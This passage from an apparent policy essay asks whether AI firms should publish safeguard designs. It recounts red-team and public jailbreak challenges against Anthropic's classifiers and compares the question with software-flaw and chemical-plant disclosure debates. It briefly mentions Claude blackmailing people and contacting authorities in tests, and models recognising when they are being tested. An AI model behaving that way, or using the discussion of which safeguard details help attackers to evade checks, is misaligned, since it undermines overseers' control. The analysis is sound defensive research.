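The paper covers the first four of the five levels of detail and part of the fifth. It describes how Anthropic generated the examples, gives the formula for training the output classifier, and includes tips for other developers. It also prints the full rules on chemical weapons and the input classifier's instructions on what to look for. Few companies have published this much about a safeguard.

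Anthropic kept the classifiers' weights and training data private. According to a footnote, the paper's outline of the method will "omit certain details to preserve system security". The prototype that outsiders attacked before publication also used a broader constitution, or set of rules, than the one printed in the paper. The prototype's constitution covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well.

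### The test before publication

Anthropic tested the prototype for two months through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people. About 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. They tried to make Claude answer ten forbidden questions with one universal jailbreak, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

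Nobody found a universal jailbreak. An answer counted as a success if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When the graders required full detail, no report succeeded on more than five. One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but it depended on a mistake in how Anthropic had installed the classifier, which design documents wouldn't have revealed.

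The prototype was far too strict to sell, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai. Anthropic had also described the architecture to the red teamers.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because he thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose the goal because making a weapon takes many steps, which they illustrate with a 50-step project. With an unguarded model, they assume a 95% chance of completing each step, so the chance of completing all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Against the prototype, they assume that an attacker as good as their best red teamer gets full detail on 60% of the steps, and half the detail on the rest, with a 50% chance of success on each of those. The average chance per step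 is then 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%, and the chance of completing all 50 is 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million.

They call this an illustration, since real steps aren't independent and a novice can ask again. The result also depends heavily on the number of steps. Under the same assumptions, an attacker attempting a three-step project has a 46% chance of success with the classifiers and an 86% chance without them. Willison's objection is therefore a good one for any harm that takes only a few answers.

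### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that introduced the paper, opened a public challenge on 3 February. Anyone could try to make a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time, and anyone could read the paper first. By the time the challenge closed on 10 February, 339 participants had held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. (Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first level, so the count apparently leaves out anyone who failed it.)

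Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one, which needed substantial changes for some questions.

The conditions favored the attackers. They learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated the busiest accounts and retrained them. The challenge began without prize money, but on 5 February Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

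Anthropic did not specify exactly which classifiers guarded the challenge. They were probably the improved classifiers from the second half of the paper, or similar ones, because all the questions were about chemical weapons. The improved classifiers blocked much less harmless traffic than the prototype, adding 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Chemists would have noticed them more, because they wrongly blocked 26% of a set of very hard chemistry questions. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, they cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

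### The successor and the retest

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a new system and retested the old design. For the retest, Anthropic built a version of the original pair of classifiers to guard Claude Sonnet 3.7. Red teamers sent it 695,000 queries and found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning methods that got at least half the normal detail on more than five of eight questions. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the red teamers who found those four reported spending 27 hours on average.

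This makes the original design look weaker than it did in the 2025 results. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, mentions one universal jailbreak against the first generation but not the four from the retest. However, when Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the attacks to difficult science questions, Claude's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

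The new system judges each answer together with the question that led to it, which the original pair did not do. Like Anthropic's cyber safeguards, it works in two stages. The first check uses little computing power and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier. The whole system adds roughly 1% to computing costs, according to Anthropic, and it flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, red teamers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

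That is a good result, but less conclusive than it sounds. At the rate seen in the retest, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities and 1.1 universal jailbreaks. If discoveries come at random, a system no stronger than the old one would have had about a 12% chance of yielding at most one high-risk vulnerability, and a 32% chance of yielding no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues also report that the bounty produced no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version, but that experts working outside the bounty then found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

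| Test | System | What testers could know of the design | Effort | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private bounty, before publication | Prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | A description of the architecture | 183 active testers, about 4,720 hours | None |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | Chemical-weapons classifiers, exact version unspecified | The published paper | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats | One, plus one borderline |
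| Retest, published January 2026 | New build of the original design | The published paper | 695,000 queries | Four |
| Test of the successor, published January 2026 | New design that judges question and answer together | The paper on the original design | About 1,736 hours, 198,000 attempts | None |

### Why the before-and-after comparison fails

The classifiers survived two months of attacks before publication and only five days after it, but this is weak evidence for secrecy because the whole difference is one universal jailbreak. If the two systems were equally hard to break and one universal jailbreak was going to turn up somewhere in the combined 8,420 hours, there was a 44% chance that it would turn up in the public challenge, which accounted for 44% of those hours.

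The earlier system was almost certainly harder to break, because its filter refused nearly half of all ordinary messages, while the later one refused hardly any. Anthropic relaxed the filter at about the same time as it published the design, so either could explain why attackers later succeeded.

The attackers differed too. Anthropic selected the participants in the private bounty, and they usually got one chance to resubmit a report after feedback. The challenge was open to everyone and gave feedback on every attempt. A larger group is more likely to include someone with an unusual idea, even if the average participant is less skilled. The prizes, the number of questions and the subject matter also changed.

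The most serious problem with this comparison is that both groups knew something about the design. The private testers had a description of the architecture, while the public could also read how Anthropic had trained the classifiers and which rules on chemical weapons it had used. So the comparison is at most between knowing the outline and knowing the details. Anthropic didn't report whether the four winners had read the paper or found it useful.

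The successor's results do not by themselves support publication either. Its testers had a year to study the paper on the original design, and they found fewer weaknesses than the testers in the retest did. But in the meantime Anthropic had changed the design to remove weaknesses that its red teamers had found by attacking a working system for money. A company can arrange such attacks without publishing anything.

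Anthropic's record outside the tests is slightly more helpful. A year after publishing the method, the company knew of no public universal jailbreak against the classifiers on its products. If the paper had made the classifiers easy to beat, someone would probably have boasted about it. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but publication may have had a moderate one, or an attacker may have succeeded and kept quiet.

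### How often safeguards fail now

How often today's safeguards fail depends on how long the attacker keeps trying. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that the institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, and that the effort its experts needed differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this difference as an increase from minutes to several hours in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak.

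Davies (2025), head of the institute's red team, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Companies therefore seem to have concentrated their defences where the harm would be greatest. Models with public weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were hardly any safer, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the improvement to companies' work on safeguards.

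More recent results are similar. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The UK AI Security Institute reported in February 2026 that it had produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. These times may not apply to an ordinary criminal, because the testers are experts and some companies have given the institute non-public versions of their classifiers.

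*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the testing organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimated cost varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while its estimates for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much lower. The $14,000 figure reflects the limit of what FAR.AI tried and does not prove that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are secure, since a well-funded group could spend more.

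All such test results warrant some caution. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often recognise that they are being tested. This could distort measurements of a model's trained refusals, but it is probably less of a problem for a separate classifier, which only scores the text it receives.

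The July results also provide weak evidence about the effects of disclosure. Anthropic had published the design of its classifiers twice by then, and its model was still one of the two hardest to break. The other came from OpenAI, which has said that it holds back sensitive details of its safeguards. So a company can publish a lot about how it builds a classifier and still have one of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Comparing companies can't show whether Claude would have been even harder to break if Anthropic had published nothing.

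### An experiment that would answer the question

Nobody seems to have published a study that gave some attackers the design of an AI safeguard and withheld it from others. Two papers from late 2026 address related questions, but neither tested knowledge of a safeguard's design. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) varied the instructions given to automated red teamers and found that this changed both the attacks they produced and the harms they uncovered. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) gave AI agents instructions for attacking or repairing flawed software and, in some tasks, hints about where in the code to look. It set attack and repair tasks around the same flaw to compare how well agents did in each role.

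A randomised trial could directly test whether knowing the design helps attackers. An organiser would recruit red teamers, group them by skill, and randomly assign half of each group to receive the design documents. Everyone would attack the same classifier, with the same questions, prizes and time limit. The main measure would be how long each person took to first get past the classifier, including any time spent reading the documents. People who never succeeded would be included in the analysis, recorded as having no success within the time limit.

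The details would need some care:

- The design would have to be unpublished. Otherwise the people without the documents could look it up, or ask an AI model that had read about it.
- The people without the documents should get something else of similar length to read, such as a general introduction to AI safeguards. If only one group got a packet of confidential papers, its members might try harder because they felt they had an advantage.
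- Everyone should get the same sample questions and scoring guides. Cunningham and colleagues gave red teamers this material and found that it made them considerably more efficient, although they didn't run a controlled comparison.
- The organiser should record how many blocked messages each person sent before succeeding, since secrecy may also make attackers easier to catch.

The hardest part would be getting enough successes. For a trial with two equal groups, a standard formula gives the number of successes needed as

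d = 4(1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln h)²

where h is how many times more likely an informed tester is to succeed in any given hour. The other two numbers are the usual allowances for chance, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If the documents doubled the rate of success, h would be 2 and the trial would need about 65 successes. If they raised it by half, it would need about 190.

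The public challenge produced one clear universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. At that rate, finding 65 would take around 240,000 hours. Finding 65 high-risk vulnerabilities, a looser standard, would still take about 3.5 million queries at the retest's rate. A practical trial would have to count something easier, such as the first detailed answer to any one question, or use a weaker classifier. It would measure how much knowing the design helps with small successes, which may differ from how much it helps with a universal jailbreak.

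Automated red teamers could make a large enough trial manageable, because an organiser can run thousands of them at once and give each a fresh start. Their instructions would have to be identical apart from the design documents, because wording alone can change the results considerably. A smaller trial with people could then test whether humans benefit to a similar degree. The UK AI Security Institute could probably run both trials, since it has the expertise and has already worked with non-public classifiers.

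The trial would be more useful with more groups. One could receive only an outline, another the training method, and a third the rules and thresholds. If the outline made no difference and the rules halved the time needed to get past the safeguards, a company could publish the outline and withhold the rules. Separate participants could try to find and repair weaknesses, with and without the documents, to test whether publication also helps defenders. A company could also change the thresholds and retrain the classifier halfway through, then measure how much of the informed group's advantage remained. That would show whether secrets that can be replaced give a classifier some of the protection that a key gives an encryption system.

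The size of any effect matters as much as whether it exists. If secrecy doubled the time an attack took, that would be useful but small compared with the 40-fold difference in effort that the UK AI Security Institute found between two models released six months apart.

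## What software and physical security have learned about disclosure

Until someone runs such a trial, the closest evidence comes from fields that have argued about disclosure for much longer. Software engineers have published flaws for decades, and researchers have measured what attackers did next. Governments have also had to decide what to disclose about military bases and chemical plants, and have often chosen secrecy.

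### Swire's model

Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, while a Second World War slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. In a 2004 paper, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire tried to work out when each is right. His model has two variables: how much disclosure would help attackers by alerting them to a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it would help defenders by teaching them how to fix a weakness or telling more of them about it.

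| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: publish | Public domain: publication makes little difference |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: tell selected defenders | Military: keep it secret |

Both slogans can therefore be right, but about different information. The programmers' slogan belongs in the top left of the table and the wartime slogan in the bottom right.

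How much disclosure helps attackers depends largely on whether they have been able to learn from earlier attacks. Swire (2001), in the early draft *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, imagines a pit covered with leaves on the path to his house. The first trespasser will probably fall in, and anyone who sees or hears about the fall will walk around the pit. Publishing the pit's location would therefore help the first trespasser a great deal but the tenth hardly at all. Secrecy is worth less when there are many attacks, when attackers learn a lot from each one, and when they share what they learn. A defender can recover some of secrecy's value by filling in the old pits and digging new ones.

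Swire thought secrecy worked poorly for firewalls, mass-market software and encryption, because attackers can easily try again and again. Secrecy works better for a military base, where attacks are rare and commanders can order a better defence without telling the public. He thought surveillance was closer to the military case, even when it runs on a computer, because a burglar can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it is there. He concluded that security alone probably didn't justify publishing the workings of Carnivore, the FBI's system for monitoring email, although there might be other reasons to do so.

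He also thought that advocates of open source claimed too much. They assume that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, that it leads to better defences, and that those defences spread to other people who need them. Any of these can be false. (A second paper by Swire, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises, adds the commercial reasons for secrecy.)

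The model ranks its variables as high or low, without numbers, and how much attackers learn from each attempt is particularly hard to judge. In *Swire on Disclosure*, a review of the working draft, Shostack pointed out that defenders may badly underestimate it, and might assume that a secret will take weeks to work out when it won't. Swire agreed that it was often hard to estimate. The same problem applies to classifiers. A skilled person who compares hundreds of blocked and unblocked messages may learn much more than the company expects, even if a single blocked message seems to reveal very little.

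### How many people are looking

A hypothetical example shows why the number of attackers matters so much. Suppose a system has one hidden weakness, and each person who probes the system has a 0.5% chance of finding that weakness in any month. If n people work independently, the probability that they all miss it for a month is 0.995ⁿ. Now suppose publishing the design doubles each person's chance to 1%.

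| | 1,000 people probing | Five people probing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the weakness is still undiscovered after one month | 0.7% | 97.5% |
| The same after one year | Effectively zero | 74% |
| Average time to the first discovery | About 6 days | About 40 months |
| Average time if the design is public | About 3 days | About 20 months |

A public chatbot is like the system with 1,000 people probing it. Someone will almost certainly find this weakness within a month, whether or not the company publishes anything, so secrecy gains the company only about three days. That could still help a company that can retrain a classifier in a few days, but it would be unwise to rely on the delay.

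A model that only a few approved organisations can use is like the system with five people probing it. Keeping that system's design secret delays discovery of a weakness by an average of 20 months, long enough for the company to find the weakness itself or replace the whole system. But limiting access matters more than secrecy. If the design is public and 1,000 people are probing the system, making the design secret delays discovery by only about three days, while cutting the number of people to five delays it by about 20 months.

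These results depend on the weakness being fairly easy to find. If each person's monthly chance of finding it were one in 100,000, then 1,000 people would have a 99% chance of not finding it in a month. The average time to discovery would be about eight years, and publication would cut that to about four. A public chatbot with a very well-hidden weakness is therefore in much the same position as a private system with an ordinary one. Universal jailbreaks for the best classifiers seem to be hard to find, so a company can't dismiss the value of secrecy just because it has millions of users.

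Evidence from software suggests that different people often fail to find the same flaw. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reported on a collection of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Over 14 years, other people also found 40% of them. That is a lot over the life of a program, but many of the flaws still stayed private for years.

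The example also assumes that people work independently, but real attackers copy each other. All 1,000 may do no better than a few original thinkers if they try the same well-known tricks, though they may do better than the formula predicts if they share what they learn from failed attempts.

### Attacks on published software flaws

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured attacks with honeypots, which are decoy computers connected to the internet. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a honeypot, so attacks on it are easy to identify. They recorded the traffic to 14 honeypots during nine periods of about a week each, between November 2002 and December 2003, and counted attempts to exploit 328 flaws chosen at random from a public database. At any given time, a flaw was secret, published without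 a patch, or published with one. The researchers could count attacks on the secret flaws because these became public later.

In the study's simplest comparison, publishing a flaw without a patch added an average of 0.74 attacks per computer per day. Patching a published flaw removed 0.48, and patching a secret one added 0.25. The 0.74 figure is less reliable than it looks because it averages eight comparisons between successive periods, and the first three account for all of it. Those three each have a standard error of about two attacks a day, and the other five average slightly below zero.

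In a regression that allowed for differences between flaws, publishing a flaw added only an estimated 0.11 attacks a day. Patching a flaw that was already public now seemed to add 0.17 attacks, reversing the earlier result. When Arora and colleagues also allowed for the time since publication and patching, the effect reversed again, and patching seemed to remove about 31 attacks a day. That is hard to reconcile with the average of 0.45 attacks a day on published flaws. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so a few popular ones could easily have distorted the results. The study is reasonable evidence that publishing flaws led to more attacks, but its estimates of how many more are unreliable.

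Its figures on timing are more useful for AI. Attackers took an average of 40 days to start attacking a flaw disclosed without a patch, but only 16 days when a patch came with it. Arora and colleagues infer that the patch gave attackers new information. An attacker can compare the program before and after the repair to see what changed. Both averages are rough because they rest on only nine weeks of observation in a little over a year, but a fix that reveals the flaw is a serious problem when users are slow to install it.

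Publishing flaws also puts pressure on software makers to fix them. Arora and colleagues cite an earlier study, which two of them co-wrote, that used records from the SecurityFocus database and from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of flaws. It found that early disclosure led companies to release patches sooner, and that they were faster with flaws that CERT/CC disclosed. A theoretical paper from the same group concluded that giving the maker a limited time to produce a patch before the flaw became public was better than permanent secrecy or instant disclosure.

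### Faster attacks that also end sooner

A later study, Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), used far more data, this time from working businesses. It compared flaws that became public immediately (full disclosure) with flaws that the discoverer first reported privately (limited disclosure). In a summary for LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham say they used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya, who summarised the paper for a university seminar. The researchers used separate statistical models for how fast attacks spread, each firm's risk of a first attack on a given day, and the number of attacks.

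Attacks spread faster after full disclosure and reached more firms, and a firm not yet attacked was more likely to suffer its first attack on any given day. The total number of attacks was about the same. They started and ended sooner, which Mitra and Ransbotham take as a sign that defenders responded faster too. The effect was larger when many other flaws were coming out at the same time, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked security staff.

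An earlier version of the work, Ransbotham and Mitra's *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), described the increase in the share of systems attacked as slight, and found slightly fewer attacks overall. The authors say their results measure a trade-off, and that weaker or poorer organisations may bear more of the harm. They don't conclude that limited disclosure is better. Discoverers chose how to disclose each flaw, so the two groups of flaws may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't fully allow for.

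The damage probably depends on what people publish as well as when. According to TMCnet (2020), research by Kenna Security, which sells software for managing vulnerabilities, and the Cyentia Institute found that when someone published exploit code before a patch was available, criminals got a head start and security teams took longer to deal with the flaw, even after the patch came out. Duo reported that the research covered the 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers were known to have exploited, out of more than 17,000 published that year. Because this sample leaves out flaws that nobody attacked, it can show how quickly attacks developed but not whether publishing code made an attack more likely.

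All of this data predates AI models that can help write exploits. Such models have probably shortened the delay between a patch and the first attack, because they can speed up the skilled, tedious work of studying the patch. They can also help software makers write patches sooner, but that does not help an organisation that takes months to install them, so the models may well favour attackers just after disclosure.

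In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Rescorla (2004) questioned whether finding and fixing flaws makes software safer. He looked for signs that programs ran out of flaws as people found them, but could not rule out that the rate of discovery stayed the same for years. If a program has a nearly endless supply of flaws, fixing one does little to stop an attacker from finding another, while announcing it puts everyone who hasn't installed the patch at risk. Classifiers may have the same problem. A company can retrain a classifier to block a jailbreak and many similar ones, but nobody knows how many different kinds remain.

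### The chemical-plant dispute

The 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act required plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to plan for accidents. By June 1999, each plant had to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a plan that included a worst-case scenario. The scenario estimated how far the harm would reach if, for example, the largest tank of chlorine failed, and how many people lived within that distance.

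The EPA intended to put the plans online, so that neighbours could see the danger and press the plants to reduce it. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that a searchable national list of worst cases would help terrorists choose targets. In 1998 the EPA agreed not to post the worst-case sections, but anyone could still request them under the Freedom of Information Act and post them.

Congress closed that route in August 1999 with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. The law exempted the worst-case data from such requests for a year, while the government assessed the terrorism risk and safety benefits of publication. It also required most plants to summarise their scenarios at a public meeting. Regulations in 2000 set up at least 50 reading rooms around the country. Visitors who show identification can read the worst-case sections for up to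 ten plants a month, regardless of location, plus those for plants near where they live or work. They can take notes but not make copies.

These rules let a resident find out in an afternoon what the plant down the road could do to the neighbourhood, but they make it hard to compare plants. Ranking all of the roughly 15,000 plants by possible deaths, at ten a month, would take 125 years.

The EPA removed the less sensitive parts of the plans from its website after the attacks of September 2001. In 2024 it put much of that information back online in a searchable tool, which it took down in April 2025. The worst-case sections stayed in the reading rooms throughout. No one can say whether the restrictions prevented an attack.

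The worst-case data fit Swire's category of information sharing. It could help an attacker who had only one chance and couldn't practise, but it could also help thousands of residents and local fire departments whom the government had no practical way to tell in secret. The reading rooms were a slow, inconvenient way to inform the public while limiting the help to attackers.

### Where AI safeguards fit

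Classifiers resemble software in some respects and guarded sites in others.

| System | Can attackers keep trying? | What an attempt reveals | Who can use published details for defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-market software | Yes, on their own copies | A lot | The maker, outside experts, and users who install the fix |
| Hidden surveillance | Yes | Very little | Mainly the owner |
| Chemical plant | Rarely | A lot, but too late for a second try | Owners, residents and emergency services |
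| Classifier on a public chatbot | Yes, until the company suspends their accounts | Usually only whether it blocked the message | The company, outside researchers and other developers |
| Safeguards on a restricted model | Only if they can get access | Usually only whether it blocked the message | The company, its reviewers and other developers |

A public classifier is most like software in that anyone can test it repeatedly and share the results, so its general design is hard to keep secret. But someone who buys a program can study it on their own computer without the maker knowing. Anyone probing a classifier has to use the company's servers, where the company may notice, unless it has published the weights.

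For defenders, a classifier is more like a military base, because one company can repair it for everyone. This addresses Shevlane and Dafoe's concern about how easily a fix spreads. It also means that one of the strongest arguments for disclosing software flaws, that thousands of users need a warning before they can protect themselves, doesn't apply to classifiers.

Of the safeguards on a public chatbot, account-level checks are most like a hidden camera. An attacker can see that a message was blocked, but may not know what made the company look at the account. The exact signs that trigger an investigation are therefore among the details most worth keeping secret. A company can say that it runs these checks without revealing the signs.

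The software studies are about flaws, so they can't be applied directly to designs. An attacker who reads a design still has to find a weakness, so publishing a design should usually speed up attacks less than publishing a flaw in the same system. But a design may keep helping attackers find new weaknesses after each repair. The small differences in Mitra and Ransbotham's early results are mildly reassuring, but they don't show how large that longer-term effect could be.

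The evidence on patches applies fairly directly to one kind of safety publication, a company's account of how it repaired a classifier. By the time the company publishes the account, it has already fixed the weakness on its own servers. Another developer that copied the original method may still have the same weakness, much like a software user who hasn't installed the patch. The company could reduce this risk by warning other developers privately and giving them time to retrain their classifiers before publishing the details.

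## What publishing costs a company against its rivals

A company helps its competitors when it warns other developers about a weakness in a classifier, and helps them more when it publishes its whole method. It might therefore keep a safeguard private even if publishing it would not help attackers.

### Commercial reasons for secrecy

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional company with the biology classifier, spent $10 million developing it, much of it on methods that failed. A rival that could read the full method might build a similar classifier for $3 million. The rival would save $7 million, but Larkfield would lose money only if customers left or it had to cut prices to keep them. If its revenue is $600 million a year and publishing moves 1% of that to the rival, Larkfield loses $6 million a year in sales. If no customer cares whose classifier is better, publishing may cost Larkfield almost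 nothing.

Some customers probably care about safety. A 2025 essay, *On closed-door AI safety research*, argues that safety and reliability are important selling points, especially with corporate customers, and that a company can profit from being known as the only safe one. A company might also hold back a method until the law becomes stricter or the public more worried, when the method would win more business. The essay acknowledges that a rival could discover the same method in the meantime.

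Safety methods can also make a model more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a way to make models behave as people intended, but it also helped turn language models into profitable chatbots. Classifiers have a smaller commercial benefit. Anthropic's newer classifiers cost far less to run than the originals, so any company that runs a filter could save money by knowing how to build them.

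Publishing a weakness can damage a company's reputation. One reader of the essay cited Anthropic's reports that Claude had blackmailed people and contacted the authorities in tests. The reader had seen many articles vilifying Claude, and thought Anthropic was being punished for being the only company to publish such research. Bad press may not reduce sales, though, and the reader gave no evidence that it had.

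A company can also embarrass itself by publishing a method that works but that it doesn't use. If Larkfield described an excellent safeguard that was too expensive to run, journalists would ask why its models didn't have it. The essay suggests some companies may prefer not to publish in that situation.

### Swire's two motives

According to Cybersecurity Wiki, Swire argues in his second paper on disclosure that organisations assess whether disclosure would help or hurt security and, largely independently, whether it would help or hurt them in the market.

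He applied both of these to open-source software, proprietary software and government systems, and found that the first two differed less than most commentators believed. Open-source programmers sometimes use gaps in their licences to keep valuable information to themselves. Cybersecurity Wiki notes that proprietary companies often disclose a lot, because large customers demand it or because they want their product to become a standard.

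The same two assessments give different answers for different parts of an AI safeguard. These are rough judgements:

| Detail | Help to attackers | Help to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| The existence of a biology filter | Little | Little |
| A cheap way to generate training examples | Probably little | A lot |
| The signs that prompt an investigation of an account | A lot | Little |
| The classifier's weights | A lot | A lot |

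Larkfield has a good commercial reason to hide its cheap method for generating examples, but only a weak security reason. It could still tell the public that it was withholding the method for security, which sounds better than wanting to stay ahead. Readers would struggle to check that claim, because they can't see the method and a commercial motive doesn't rule out a security motive.

This doesn't show that any AI company has used security as an excuse. But when a company's redaction policy cites both reasons together, as OpenAI's does, readers can't tell whether it has. A company can reduce suspicion by giving a separate reason for each redaction and letting an outside reviewer read the redacted text, as Anthropic did for parts of its February 2026 risk report.

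### Why silence can also be costly

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a reason to expect companies to disclose voluntarily. A seller with a good product wants to prove that it is good, so buyers should be suspicious of a seller who offers no proof.

In a simple hypothetical market, five AI firms have safety levels from 1 to 5. Customers will pay one unit for each level of safety they think they are getting. A firm can prove its level for free or stay silent, and customers assume each silent firm has the average level of all silent firms.

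| Firms still silent | Level customers assume | Firms that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

Every firm but the worst ends up disclosing, and customers can work out the level of the worst from its silence.

Now suppose disclosure costs one unit. Firm 5 still discloses, because it keeps 4 units and would get only 3 by staying silent. The remaining four firms average 2.5, so firm 4 discloses too and keeps 3. Firms 1 to 3 then average 2. Firm 3 would also keep 2 if it disclosed, so it gains nothing by doing so, and disclosure stops there. Customers now overrate firm 1 and underrate firm 3. If disclosure cost two units, even firm 5 would gain nothing from it, and all five firms could stay silent.

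How much ground an AI company loses to its rivals by publishing depends on what it discloses. It can publish test results showing how well a filter works (level four of the five levels of detail) without explaining how it built the filter (level three). Rivals learn much less from the results than from the method. By this argument, companies with strong safeguards have a good reason to publish their results but a weaker reason to publish their designs.

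### Where the example fails for AI

In the example, firm 1 can't pretend to be firm 5, but in reality any AI company can say its safeguards are strong, and customers usually can't check. Independent tests like FAR.AI's leaderboard help, but they cover only a few models and kinds of attack.

Customers also have to notice when a company hasn't published something and draw the right conclusion. Most people who use a chatbot never read a system card, so they won't notice if one omits a failure rate. Even careful readers may struggle, because safety isn't measured on a single scale. A company with a good biology filter and a poor cyber filter can publish the biology results and say little about the rest.

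Customers may not want to pay for protection against catastrophic risks. One commenter on the safety-hoarding essay wrote that, as a customer, he wouldn't care at all about such risks from his supplier, because they affect all of humanity. A shop that buys a model to answer questions about deliveries gains almost nothing from a better bioweapons filter. A biology laboratory may even prefer a weaker filter, because a strict one sometimes blocks its work.

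The example also gives every firm the same disclosure cost, but the company with the best method may lose the most by publishing it. If the cost were 2.5 units for firm 5 and 1 unit for each of the others, firm 5 would do better by staying silent. Firm 4 would then gain nothing by disclosing, and all five could stay silent.

A firm has to know its safety level before it can disclose it. Anthropic, for example, went almost a year without noticing that its bioweapon classifiers were off for its contractors.

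AI companies therefore probably lose less by staying silent than the example suggests. Large business customers are the most likely exception, because they can refuse to sign a contract until they get answers. But they can get those answers under a confidentiality agreement, which doesn't help the public.

### What staff have said about unpublished research

*On closed-door AI safety research* introduced the term "safety hoarding" to mean keeping important safety research private, at least temporarily, for commercial gain. Its writer is confident that leading AI companies keep some safety research internal, but much less confident about why. Writing a good paper takes time, teams want to use a result before they write about it, and small engineering improvements may not seem worth publishing. The writer thinks ordinary reasons like these probably explain most unpublished safety work, and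 doesn't count withholding jailbreaks as hoarding.

Accounts conflict on how freely OpenAI publishes its safety research. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked there, wrote in July 2025 that many people worked on safety but most of their work wasn't published, and that OpenAI should do more to publish it. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said the company published most of its research relevant to existential risk, though he added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish research drawing attention to such risks. A former policy researcher said that research describing a problem was much harder to publish if it didn't offer a solution.

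These accounts could all be true of different teams. French-Owen was mainly describing practical work on problems like abuse and bioweapons, which is closer to the safeguards companies put around their models, while Gao was talking about research on existential risk.

In late 2023, a prominent Anthropic employee told the essay's writer that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. A senior researcher later said that staff were "generally very free to publish things" but had to weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort.

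This evidence is thin. It comes from a handful of people, some of them anonymous, and employees can report that work stayed unpublished more reliably than they can explain why. The essay suggests counting the safety papers and other papers each company publishes over time. This could show whether companies had become more secretive, but it would miss research that nobody outside the company knows about.

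### Publication limits at Google DeepMind

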